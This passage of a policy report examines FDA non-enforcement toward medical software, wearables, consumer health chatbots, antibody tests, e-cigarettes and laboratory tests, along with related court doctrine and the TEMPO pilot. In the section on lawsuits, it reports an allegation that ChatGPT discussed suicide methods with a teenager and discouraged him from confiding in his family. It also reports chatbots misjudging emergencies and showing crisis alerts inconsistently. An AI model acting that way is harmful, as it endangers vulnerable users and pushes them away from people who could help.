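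Part of the problem may have been that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so the model could score well by detecting their suspicion. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the alert in two county emergency departments. The alert caught only 14.7 percent of sepsis cases, with a median warning time of zero minutes. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the original model and found an AUC of 0.65, with large differences between hospitals.

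Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The new version was better at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. When the researchers set it to catch 60 percent of cases, between 13 and 26 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, roughly twice the original's rate. Staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that began within the next 12 hours. The test also left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because the model cannot score them reliably. These patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan.

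The four health systems were already using the new alerts, which could have made the model look more accurate than it was. An alert may prompt a doctor to order blood cultures and antibiotics, and the researchers used those orders to help identify sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by running the second version at Mass General Brigham without showing doctors the scores. The model's AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94, depending on the definition of sepsis. At a threshold that caught 82 percent of cases under the definition used to train the model, about one in nine flagged patients had sepsis.

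These studies show that the original alert worked badly and that its successor works better, but not how many patients either version harmed. A missed alert injures a patient only if staff notice the sepsis later than they would have without the software, for example because they have come to rely on it. False alarms can lead to unnecessary antibiotics, and staff may learn to ignore later alerts. Wong and colleagues state that their 2026 study was not designed to measure effects on deaths.

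Such failures are also easier to discover in hospitals, which hold both the scores and the patients' records. Even so, the correction was slow and incomplete, and by Epic's own count more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version in August 2025. A person wearing a blood pressure band at home usually has no comparable record to check it against.

### Readings from wearables

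Blood pressure estimates are the most direct test of the FDA's wellness policy, but the policy has explicitly covered them only since January 2026. Strokes and heart disease caused by untreated hypertension can take years to appear, so even a perfect reporting system would have recorded few by now.

Accuracy is quicker to measure, but a low average error can mislead. A band that always showed a normal reading would have a small average error in a group of mostly healthy people but miss everyone with hypertension. A model could also appear accurate by staying close to the cuff readings that users enter at the start to calibrate it. A good test would include people with high blood pressure and people whose pressure had changed since calibration.

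On 23 January 2026, less than three weeks after revising the wellness policy, the FDA published draft guidance on how makers of cuffless blood pressure devices should test them. *Blood pressure, wearables, and FDA General Wellness Guidance*, by the consultancy Hardian Health, explains that the draft applies to products regulated as medical devices, not to those covered by the wellness policy. Two bands with the same sensor could therefore need very different evidence. Hardian Health expects people with hypertension to use a wellness band to check whether their blood pressure is healthy, regardless of how the band is labelled.

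The evidence on blood oxygen comes mainly from hospital oximeters. Sjoding and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2020 that these devices missed dangerously low oxygen more often in Black patients than in white patients. Among patients whose oximeter reading seemed acceptable, at 92 to 96 percent, a blood test found a level below 88 percent in 11.7 percent of Black patients and 3.6 percent of white patients. FDA review had not prevented this error. A wellness oximeter that also shines light through the skin could have the same fault, and its maker does not have to give the FDA test results for different skin tones before selling it.

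Watches and rings sold as able to measure blood glucose without piercing the skin could cause harm much faster. In February 2024 the FDA warned the public not to use them and said it had authorised none. Someone with diabetes who trusts a falsely high reading may take too much insulin and lose consciousness within hours. Selling these products for managing diabetes was illegal, so any injuries would be evidence of weak policing rather than a lenient policy. Buyers may not notice the difference between these products and similar sensors that qualify under the wellness policy.

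### Medical advice from chatbots

The most widely reported test of a consumer health chatbot appeared in February 2026, weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the chatbot on 60 cases written by clinicians, each under 16 sets of circumstances. It compared the chatbot's advice on urgency in the 960 responses with the judgement of three physicians. The chatbot did well on cases of intermediate urgency. But it underestimated the urgency of 52 percent of emergencies and overestimated that of 65 percent of non-urgent cases, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. NDTV reported that the chatbot's crisis alerts also appeared inconsistently when the simulated user described suicidal thoughts.

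A reply the following month, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), objected to how the researchers had asked the questions. The chatbot had to choose one of four letters, use only the information in a single message, and state its confidence as a number, and it could not ask the user anything. In a real conversation, a chatbot could ask whether chest pain had spread to the arm, and might then give better advice. The 52 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often the service misjudges emergencies in ordinary use.

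But real conversations have their own problems. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use either one of three language models or whatever source they would normally use at home. Each participant imagined being the patient in a written scenario, named possible conditions, and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

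Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right action in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2 percent. The control group did better than these users at naming conditions and about equally well at choosing an action.

The transcripts suggest why. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. Users also failed to recognize which of the model's suggestions were correct. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

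Bean and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now old. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* collected 150 responses to questions about breathing problems from each of three later models. ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency in 4.7 percent of its responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3 percent and Grok 4.1 in 13.3 percent. In high-risk cases, the rates rose to 8, 16 and 22 percent. These results look much better than those for ChatGPT Health, but the questions and scoring were different. The study also did not measure what people did after reading the answers, which was where Bean and colleagues found the largest losses.

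### Lawsuits over emotional harm

The most serious allegations involve people who used chatbots for emotional support. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company that offers chatbot characters, over the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at sixteen, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI has denied responsibility.

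In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. At that stage a court assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they could support a legal claim, so the judge did not decide whether the chatbot caused the death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, leaving that question undecided.

Chat logs record what a chatbot wrote to a person in crisis, which hospital records would not, but they cannot establish what the person would have done without it. A handful of cases also cannot establish a rate of harm, because nobody outside the companies knows how many vulnerable people had similar conversations and came to no harm or were persuaded to get help. The benefits seen in the Therabot trial may not carry over to general chatbots, because participants used a specially trained product and had researchers monitoring them.

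### Failures among reviewed devices

Some products that pass FDA review also fail. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices to the agency's recall database. Sixty devices, or 6.3 percent, accounted for 182 recalls. Manufacturers attributed 109 of these recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for all devices cleared through 510(k).

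Devices whose makers reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after the researchers adjusted for company type, medical specialty and year of clearance. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern among 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled. The recall rate was 7.8 percent for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6 percent for those with one. The link was much less certain once they accounted for other device features.

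Wellness products have few recalls partly because the FDA does not examine them, so these figures do not mean that reviewed devices are more dangerous. A recall happens only when someone finds a fault and acts on it, and companies with more customers and better monitoring may find more faults.

Records of harm are sparse even where reporting is compulsory. Ren and colleagues also searched for their 903 devices in the FDA's database of adverse event reports and in safety notices from 18 European countries, and found nothing for 826, including 22 of the 43 recalled devices. The search relied on matching product names, so it may have missed some reports. Still, enforcing the reporting duty for wellness products would probably reveal only some of the harm they cause.

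Clearance also does not usually mean that a device has been shown to help patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that nearly all cleared AI devices have no linked prospective study of outcomes that matter to patients. A comparison that assumes every reviewed product is safe and useful would therefore overstate the harm from lenient enforcement.

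### Benefits, delay and a fair comparison

Regulatory tolerance let a weak sepsis model spread, but it also let stronger ones reach patients early. Bayesian Health, a competitor of Epic, launched in 2021 and the next year published studies of about 750,000 patients that reported earlier detection and fewer deaths. The FDA received the company's application in March 2025 and cleared its device on 30 April 2026 (FDA, 2026). Hospitals had been using the company's software for years by then.

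One of those customers, the Californian health system MemorialCare, reported that mortality fell by 3.6 percentage points when clinicians responded to the software's warnings (MedCity News, *How Bayesian Health's Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives*, 2026). If the software caused all of that difference, it would prevent 36 deaths for every 1,000 such patients, and a year's delay would lead to many avoidable deaths. But clinicians may respond faster to patients who are easier to treat, so the true effect could be much smaller. Review also had some value. The company's founder, Suchi Saria, called clearance "only the floor" and described years of work with the FDA on missed cases, excessive alerts and monitoring after sale.

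A chatbot's benefit depends on what its users would otherwise do. Bean and colleagues cite surveys in which one in six American adults consulted a chatbot about health at least monthly. Some of them could have seen a doctor that day, while others would have searched the internet or done nothing. The same mediocre advice could harm someone who could have seen a doctor and help someone who would have done nothing.

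To test the wellness policy fairly, researchers would need to know how many people use each product, so that they could compare rates of harm instead of totals. They would also need to measure the same outcomes for reviewed and unreviewed products. They could randomly give people with undiagnosed hypertension a wellness band, a cleared device or neither, then check everyone's blood pressure with a cuff and record who sought treatment and how soon. Hospitals could test sepsis software by switching on the alerts at randomly chosen dates and comparing deaths and the time to antibiotics before and after.

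These trials would measure only products that exist. To judge the whole policy, researchers would also have to estimate which products FDA review would have delayed or blocked, and how much good or harm those products did in the meantime. The FDA has not published the data needed for this estimate, and without registration it cannot list the products to include.

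## How a decision not to enforce is challenged or reversed

Someone who believes the FDA's wellness policy is hurting people could ask a court to order the agency to enforce the law, but US courts rarely issue such orders. The leading case also involved the FDA, though it was about executions.

### Why courts rarely order an agency to enforce

In the early 1980s, prisoners facing execution by lethal injection in Oklahoma and Texas petitioned the FDA to seize the drugs from prisons and recommend prosecutions. The agency had approved the drugs for medical purposes but not for executions, and the prisoners argued that untrained staff might cause them a slow and painful death. The FDA refused, saying that its jurisdiction was unclear and that it would decline to act even if it had jurisdiction, because it saw no serious danger to public health. An appeals court found the refusal irrational and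 ordered the agency "to fulfill its statutory function".

In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices voted to reverse that order. Eight of them held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce. They reasoned that an agency is better placed than a court to judge whether someone broke the law, whether it would win the case and whether its staff would do more good elsewhere. A refusal also generally doesn't restrict anyone's liberty or property, while a company that the agency does pursue can defend itself in court. They compared the refusal to a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges.

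Congress can override the presumption by specifying when an agency must act. It had not done so in the FDA's case, because the statute only "authorized" the health secretary to conduct investigations. A law on union elections, however, required the labor secretary to sue after finding probable cause of a violation. In 1975 the Court let a union member challenge a refusal to sue under that law.

The Court also left open two situations in which the presumption might not apply. In one, an agency refuses to act solely because it believes it lacks jurisdiction. In the other, it has "consciously and expressly adopted a general policy" so extreme that it abdicates its duties under the statute. As an example of abdication, the Court cited a 1973 case in which federal officials had failed to enforce civil rights law against segregated schools. Justice Brennan added other refusals that courts might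 review, such as one that violates constitutional rights or one made in return for a bribe. Justice Marshall rejected the presumption altogether. He would have let courts review refusals but defer to an agency that had more pressing work, as he thought the FDA did.

Abdication is hard to prove. Opponents of a Nuclear Regulatory Commission decision argued it and lost, according to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, because neither the statute nor the commission's own rules limited its discretion enough. Challengers must also show that the refusal to enforce injured them in a way a court can remedy. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court held that two states challenging federal priorities for arresting immigrants could not meet this test.

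A written policy of not enforcing a law against a whole class of products is easier to challenge in court than a single refusal to enforce, because a judge can compare the policy's text with the statute without second-guessing how the agency handled one set of facts. Health groups defeated the FDA's policy on e-cigarettes this way in 2019.

### What a company can rely on

Companies face the opposite risk, that the agency will start enforcing. If the FDA withdrew its wellness policy and then sought to penalise the wristband's maker for sales made while the policy was in force, could the maker cite the policy in its defence?

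Law professor Zachary Price addressed such questions in "Reliance on Nonenforcement", an article in the *William & Mary Law Review*. His colleague Dodson, in *Zach Price on Reliance on Executive Nonenforcement*, gives the example of a police officer who lets a speeding driver off with a warning, which does not entitle the driver to speed the following week.

Price argues that companies generally cannot rely on a promise of non-enforcement as a defence. If such promises bound later administrations, a president could in effect repeal an act of Congress. US courts have been more sympathetic to people whom officials wrongly told that their conduct was legal. In 1965, for example, the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a protester in Louisiana after police had told demonstrators where they could stand. In its wellness policy, the FDA says only that it does not intend to examine companies'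 products, which does not assure the companies that their conduct is legal.

Price allows exceptions where enforcement would be especially unfair. Take Care's *When Due Process Reliance Defenses May Bar Enforcement* discusses marijuana businesses that reported their activities to state authorities while a federal non-enforcement policy was in effect. On this argument, federal prosecutors should not be able to use those reports against the businesses but could still prove a case with other evidence. The same reasoning would matter to any company that had to report its product's failures in return for leniency.

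Congress can offer firmer protection than a prosecutor's policy without changing the underlying law. Take Care describes a budget provision that stopped the Justice Department from spending money to prosecute people who followed their state's medical marijuana law. Prosecutors could waive their own policy but not this limit. The conduct remained illegal, however, and Congress could drop the provision from a later budget.

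A company can also demand that the agency explain its decision. In 2020 the Supreme Court blocked the government from ending a programme that protected people who had come to the country illegally as children, because officials had not properly considered how those people had relied on it. But the programme also let participants work legally, and the Court treated it as more than a decision not to enforce. In 2025 the Court largely rejected a complaint by e-cigarette companies that the FDA had unfairly changed the requirements for their applications. The FDA can therefore usually change its policy if it gives good reasons. It used guidance alone to tighten its policy on decision support in 2022 and to loosen it in 2026.

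### State officials and injured users

When an agency declines to act, individuals and organisations can still bring civil claims, as Dowd notes in *Heckler v. Chaney (1985)*. They cannot enforce the FDA's statute themselves, but someone who had a stroke after months of falsely normal readings could sue the wristband's maker under state law for negligence or failure to warn. That person would have to prove that the readings contributed to the stroke.

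Avoiding review can weaken a company's defence against lawsuits. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that full premarket approval protects a device's maker from many claims under state law. A wellness band has no such approval, so its maker cannot use this defence.

State attorneys general can sue under consumer protection laws. In 2023 the e-cigarette company Juul agreed to pay $462 million to six states and the District of Columbia, which had accused it of marketing to minors. Its products had been on sale under the FDA's leniency for much of the period in question. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies over accuracy claims the state considered misleading. The company's AI software summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff, and Texas did not need to decide whether it was a medical device.

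### Antibody tests in the pandemic

On 16 March 2020 the FDA let companies sell COVID-19 antibody tests without authorisation. These tests detect signs of a past infection but cannot diagnose a current one. A developer had to validate its test, notify the FDA and state that the agency had not reviewed it. Only laboratories certified for complex work could use the tests. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), the FDA wanted to save its reviewers for diagnostic tests, which seemed more urgent.

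The market grew quickly. BioSpace's *Concerns Over Open-Door Policy for COVID-19 Tests Cited in New FDA Letter* reports that 37 test makers had notified the FDA by the end of March. The inspector general counted 164 commercial tests on sale under the policy by the end of April.

Many of the antibody tests were poor. In *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19*, West, Kobokovich and colleagues (2021) describe how Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on tests in the mistaken belief that they could diagnose active infections. The manufacturer advertised a specificity of 97 percent, meaning the test would correctly clear 97 of every 100 people without antibodies. The actual figure was close to 20 percent, so about 80 of those 100 people would have tested positive. The FDA had also listed unreviewed tests on its website, which West and colleagues say gave them unearned legitimacy.

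The FDA tightened the policy on 4 May, seven weeks after issuing it. It gave commercial manufacturers ten business days to apply for emergency authorisation. It also set targets of at least 90 percent for sensitivity, the share of people with antibodies whom a test detects, and 95 percent for specificity. Shah and Shuren (2020), both senior FDA officials, explained in *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests* that the balance of risks had shifted as the agency authorised more tests and received independent data on their accuracy. They still defended the original policy as appropriate for March.

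Even a test that met the targets could mislead people when few had been infected. Suppose 50 people in a group of 1,000 have antibodies. The test identifies 45 of them but also gives a positive result to about 48 of the other 950. More than half of the positive results are wrong, and someone who trusts a false positive may stop taking precautions.

The independent data came from the National Cancer Institute, which ran the tests on 30 blood samples with antibodies and 80 without. By early 2021 the FDA had found that two-thirds of the authorisation requests for tests the institute evaluated lacked adequate performance data. It had also removed 225 tests from its website, sent 15 warning letters and put 88 firms on an import alert. Jeffrey Shuren, who led the FDA's device centre, had changed his mind about the March policy. In an article with his colleague Timothy Stenzel, he called it "flawed"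 and wrote that the agency would not permit such sales again. Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA's Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests* (2021) reproduces the article at length.

The policy changed in weeks, but removing tests from the market took much longer. *FDA Took Steps to Help Make Tests Available* (2022), by Congress's auditor, the GAO, reports that one commercial antibody test stayed on the FDA's list for 359 days before the agency declined to authorise it. West and colleagues found no recalls of tests that companies had already sold. Nobody counted how many people caught or spread the virus because of a false result.

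When monkeypox spread in 2022, the FDA returned to non-enforcement for antibody tests, but more narrowly. Fierce Biotech's *Inspector general finds FDA's early COVID diagnostic policies came at a cost* reports that the agency allowed unauthorised tests only in laboratories at academic medical centres, where professionals would use the results alongside other tests.

### E-cigarettes and the postponed deadlines

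In 2009 Congress required companies to get the FDA's permission before selling a new tobacco product. The FDA extended this requirement to e-cigarettes, cigars and other products in August 2016, adding about 25,000 products. It let companies keep selling products already on the market while they prepared applications. E-cigarette makers had until August 2018 to apply, and could then keep selling for up to another year while the FDA reviewed their products.

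The FDA first extended the deadlines by three months. In August 2017 it postponed them to 2021 for products that people burn, such as cigars, and to 2022 for e-cigarettes. Products could then stay on sale until the agency reached a decision, however long that took.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other health groups sued the FDA in 2018, and the agency argued that *Chaney* protected its decision. Judge Paul Grimm of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland ruled against the agency on 15 May 2019 in *American Academy of Pediatrics v. Food and Drug Administration*. FDA Law Blog's *Holidays and Red Herrings* explains that he read the statute as plainly barring these products from the market without the FDA's approval. On that reading, the agency had suspended a requirement that Congress had made mandatory.

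According to Midpage's *Am. Acad. Pediatrics v. Food & Drug Admin*, the judge accepted that the postponement had injured the groups by depriving them of information that companies' applications would have produced. He found that the FDA had in effect amended the law without inviting public comment, and he struck the policy down. In a second opinion, *American Academy of Pediatrics v. Food and Drug Administration* (U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, 2019), he made clear that the FDA could still set a grace period by guidance if it took comments first.

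That second opinion, of 12 July, set new deadlines. The health groups wanted companies to apply within four months. The FDA warned that this could abruptly clear the market and drive former smokers back to cigarettes, and it proposed ten months. The judge agreed to ten months and allowed products to stay on sale for up to a year after that during review. He had little sympathy for companies that said they needed more time, and described their rate of applications as "shockingly low". Companies got some extra months because they had relied on the FDA's policy, but this reliance did not give them a right to keep selling.

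### How far the postponement explains youth vaping

The National Youth Tobacco Survey, a federal survey of students, asks whether they have used e-cigarettes in the past 30 days. These are the figures for high school students:

| Year | Share using e-cigarettes | What had happened by the time of the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 11.3% | The FDA's authority over e-cigarettes was new or about to begin |
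| 2017 | 11.7% | The original deadlines were still in place or had moved by three months |
| 2018 | 20.8% | The FDA had postponed applications to 2022 |
| 2019 | 27.5% | The lawsuit was under way |
| 2020 | 19.6% | The court had set a deadline, which had not yet arrived |
| 2021 | 11.3% | The deadline had passed, but pandemic changes to the survey make comparison unreliable |
| 2022 | 14.1% | The FDA had rejected many flavoured products |
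| 2023 | 10.0% | Reviews and enforcement continued |
| 2024 | 7.8% | Reviews and enforcement continued |

In a letter to the court, the American Academy of Pediatrics (2018) and its fellow plaintiffs blamed the rise "at least in significant part" on the postponement. The dates only partly support this claim. Even under the original schedule, e-cigarette makers would not have had to apply until August 2018, after that year's survey, so the same products could have been on sale during the first large jump. The postponement could have contributed to that jump only indirectly, for example by making companies less cautious about advertising because review was years away.

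The case is somewhat stronger for 2019. Without the long postponement, companies that had not applied by November 2018 would have faced enforcement. But companies that had applied could have kept selling until late 2019, and Juul, the market leader, could afford to apply. Juul also had a small device with a high dose of nicotine, and the FDA told the court there was substantial evidence that manufacturers had targeted young people with flavours and advertising. The postponement probably explains some of the rise but not most of it.

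The earlier decision to leave unreviewed e-cigarettes on sale from 2016 had a larger effect. If the FDA had enforced the law from the first day, almost no e-cigarettes would have remained legally on the market. Fewer teenagers would probably have started using them, but some adults might have gone back to smoking. The FDA acknowledged that it lacked the data to say how well e-cigarettes help people quit smoking.

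The court's deadline does not fully explain the later decline either, because use had already fallen by early 2020. In the preceding months Congress had raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21, Juul had withdrawn most of its flavours, and an outbreak of lung injuries had alarmed people who vaped.

The reversal took years to carry out. ACS CAN's *Deeming Rule Litigation* reports that an appeals court ended the industry's challenge on 4 May 2020. The pandemic then delayed the application deadline to September, when companies submitted applications for more than six million products. The FDA had approved only 12 through its full review for new tobacco products between 2013 and mid-2019. It authorised its first e-cigarette in October 2021 and did not authorise Juul's until July 2025.

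In July 2026 several of the same groups challenged a new FDA policy on tobacco products in the same court. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Campaign for Tobacco Free Kids v. FDA* (2026) accuses the agency of "express and deliberate abdication". The groups object that the FDA publishes a list of the products it will not take action against, which they say makes it easier to sell those products unlawfully. FDA Law Blog's *A New FDA Tobacco Enforcement Guidance Lawsuit* attributes the choice of court to their 2019 victory there.

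Someone challenging the wellness policy could use some of their arguments, because the FDA also suspended premarket review for that whole class of products without first inviting public comment. But the claim that the agency abdicated its responsibilities would be weaker, because the policy covers only low-risk products. A consumer group would also have to show that the policy deprived it of information it was legally entitled to, which is hard to do while nobody has established which wellness products are devices.

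### Laboratory-developed tests

A laboratory-developed test is one that a single laboratory designs, makes and performs. When Congress passed the device law in 1976, such tests were mostly simple and served local patients. The FDA later said the tests were devices but generally did not enforce its requirements for them. Laboratories then developed complex genetic tests and sold them to patients across the country.

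In 2015 the FDA published 20 case studies of tests that it said had harmed patients or could have. It warned, for example, that a false positive from an ovarian cancer test could lead a woman to have healthy ovaries removed. The Association for Molecular Pathology, which represents many of the professionals who develop such tests, disputed the agency's account. The case studies showed that some tests were unreliable but could not show how common the problem was.

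The government's position changed repeatedly. In 2014 the FDA proposed to phase out its leniency toward laboratory-developed tests, then shelved the plan. During the pandemic it required laboratories to seek emergency authorisation for their COVID-19 tests. The health department overruled it in August 2020, announcing that the FDA could not require review of any laboratory-developed test without first issuing a formal rule. FDA Law Blog's *FDA, Testing, and COVID-19* welcomed the change because laboratories could offer new tests faster. The department withdrew the policy in November 2021. Congress considered a bill that would have settled the question but did not pass it.

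In May 2024, the FDA issued a formal rule to end its leniency toward laboratory-developed tests in five stages over four years, starting with adverse event reporting and finishing with premarket review. It estimated that about 1,200 laboratories offered some 80,000 of these tests and that compliance would cost around $1.3 billion a year. To limit disruption, the agency adopted a new non-enforcement policy under which it would generally not require premarket review of tests already on sale.

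Laboratory groups sued, and on 31 March 2025 Judge Sean Jordan of the Eastern District of Texas struck down the rule before its first stage took effect. He held that a laboratory-developed test is a service performed by professionals rather than a physical product, and so is not a device. He also held that Congress had regulated laboratories under a separate law. The FDA did not appeal, and in September 2025 it restored the previous wording of its regulations.

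For decades, the FDA claimed authority over the tests but seldom acted on it, so laboratories had little reason to challenge the claim. When the agency finally tried to use that authority, a large industry had a strong reason to sue, and the court ruled that the authority did not exist. The makers of wellness wearables could bring a similar challenge, since no court has ruled on WHOOP's argument that its blood pressure feature is not a device.

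### What made reversal quick or slow

The three cases differ in several ways that could explain how quickly the FDA changed course:

| | Antibody tests | E-cigarettes | Laboratory-developed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Products affected** | 164 commercial tests by the end of April 2020 | About 25,000 tobacco products, including cigars | About 80,000 tests |
| **Users' dependence** | Low, since the tests were new and rarely guided care | High, because nicotine is addictive | High, since doctors use the tests routinely |
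| **Legal authority** | Clear | Clear, and the court held that review was mandatory | Disputed, then rejected in court |
| **Data on harm** | Laboratory results within weeks | A national survey every year | Individual cases |
| **What started the reversal** | Bad tests and pressure from Congress | A lawsuit by health groups | The FDA's own rule |
| **Outcome** | A stricter policy after seven weeks | A court deadline almost two years after the postponement | No reversal |

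Three cases are too few to show how much each factor mattered. The COVID-19 diagnostic tests that the FDA also allowed on the market before review are a closer comparison, because the agency and the emergency were the same.

The FDA soon had evidence that many of these tests were faulty. When it examined the first 125 authorisation requests from laboratories in 2020, it found design or validation problems in 82. Officials told GAO that by autumn they thought the risks of unreviewed tests had begun to outweigh the benefits. Yet 370 COVID-19 tests of all kinds were still available without authorisation in September 2021, and the agency did not move to phase out the unreviewed laboratory tests until that November.

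Data on harm were therefore not enough to make the FDA act quickly. Laboratories had developed 285 of the 370 tests, and the health department had told the FDA in August 2020 that it could not require review of such tests. The other 85 came from commercial manufacturers, and for these the volume of work was probably a bigger obstacle. The FDA received nearly 3,400 requests for COVID-19 tests by the end of 2021, and its average review time rose from 3 days to 65.

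An agency can withdraw a policy in a day, but it then has to review the products or remove them from sale. The number of sellers matters partly because it increases this workload. The longer the agency waits, the more products it must deal with and the more people depend on them. The FDA could find the COVID-19 tests because developers had to notify it before selling them. It has no such list for wellness products, so if it withdrew its policy on them, it would first have to find out who was selling them.

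GAO recommended that the FDA decide in advance when it would start and stop tolerating unauthorised tests in a future emergency, and the health department agreed.

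## Non-enforcement with conditions attached

An agency that took GAO's advice could also settle in advance what it wanted from companies in return for leniency, which is usually data. A complete policy of conditional non-enforcement has six parts:

- eligibility, or which companies and products may take part
- evidence at entry, or what a company must show before the leniency begins
- limits on use, such as where the company may sell the product and to whom
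- reporting, or what the company must tell the regulator and how often
- duration, or when the leniency runs out if nobody acts
- grounds for ending it early

By this standard, the FDA's wellness policy is little more than an eligibility test. The agency added accuracy targets and a deadline to its antibody test policy only after poor tests had gone on sale.

### TEMPO and the Medicare payments behind it

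In December 2025 the FDA announced the Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) pilot, which has most of the six parts. The agency's chief of staff, Jim Traficant, called it a "regulatory sandbox", according to McDermott+'s *ACCESS + TEMPO*.

TEMPO depends on a ten-year experiment in how Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, pays for chronic care. Medicare has usually paid for particular services and devices, and has seldom covered digital health products. Under the experiment, called ACCESS, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) makes recurring payments to organisations that manage a patient's condition, and pays in full only if enough of their patients improve. For high blood pressure, CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of lowering a patient's reading by 10 mmHg or reaching a guideline-based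 goal. The share of patients who must meet their targets rises each year. CMS can remove organisations that do badly, and plans to publish each one's results, adjusted for patients' risk.

ACCESS began on 5 July 2026. Participating organisations must normally use devices that the FDA has authorised for the purpose. TEMPO lets a small number of manufacturers supply devices without that authorisation, so Medicare can pay for care that uses a device while its maker is still gathering evidence for review.

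The announcement, FDA's *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025), limits the pilot to devices that patients use as part of outpatient treatment supervised by a clinician. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas:

- high blood pressure, abnormal blood lipids, obesity and prediabetes
- diabetes, chronic kidney disease and heart disease caused by narrowed arteries
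- chronic pain in muscles, bones or joints
- depression and anxiety

CMS will add lung disease, substance use disorder and help with quitting tobacco to ACCESS in 2027, according to *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* (Vaidya, 2026).

The FDA excludes any device that could pose a serious risk to patients' health, safety or welfare. It also accepts only manufacturers based in the United States, so that it can inspect them and see their records. A company first sends a short statement of interest. The FDA then asks promising candidates for more, and it lists seven kinds of information that "may be helpful":

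1. a description of the device and the claims its maker wants to make
2. data showing that it is adequately safe, works as designed and can reasonably be expected to help patients
3. information about the company's quality management
4. a plan for reducing risks and for collecting and reporting data from ordinary use
5. performance goals and a plan for the statistical analysis
6. a timeline for collecting the data and applying for marketing authorisation
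7. a plan for interim reports, for example every six months, on adverse events, new risks and progress

The second item sets a lower standard than ordinary review, in which the FDA looks for reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective. Under the fifth, a company names its goals in advance, which prevents the common abuse of picking the measure that looks best once the results are in.

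A manufacturer that sells the device outside ACCESS loses the benefit of the pilot for those sales. FDA's question-and-answer page, *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, also says that the agency generally expects participants to register and list their devices, so FDA will have the list of products that it lacks for wellness wearables. FDA may excuse a company from some quality rules, but only after asking which ones the company does not meet.

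The weakest part of TEMPO is how the enforcement discretion ends. The FDA expects every participant to apply for authorisation eventually, but it negotiates a timeline with each one instead of setting a common deadline. ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO* explains that the agency can narrow or withdraw its discretion if safety concerns arise or a company misses its milestones, and that it has not defined the evidence thresholds or the duration in advance. A company that falls six months behind in its data collection cannot tell from the published terms whether it will lose its protection.

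The FDA has also not explained what happens to patients if an application fails. In *You Better Move Fast*, Newberger (2025) finds it "extraordinarily odd" to require authorisation for a device that clinicians already use and Medicare already pays for. But any temporary policy must end in authorisation or withdrawal, and withdrawal is easier with forty manufacturers than with an unknown number. Newberger also doubts whether the statute lets the FDA admit some devices to the market without authorisation while requiring it for similar devices outside the pilot, and this objection is harder to answer.

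### The first four companies

The FDA chose Dexcom, a maker of glucose sensors, as the first participant on 22 July 2026. Three others had joined by 21 August, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot*:

- Dexcom's Glucose Health Program combines real-time glucose data with AI-generated insights. It is meant to help screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes, and may help people with prediabetes to lower their blood glucose.
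- Cadence's HypertensionOS proposes starting or adjusting drugs for people with stage 2 hypertension, generally a reading of at least 140 over 90.
- Limbic's Unpacked uses an AI voice agent to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone, with a clinician overseeing it.
- SonderMind's phone app is for adults with moderate depression or anxiety who are also having therapy or taking medication.

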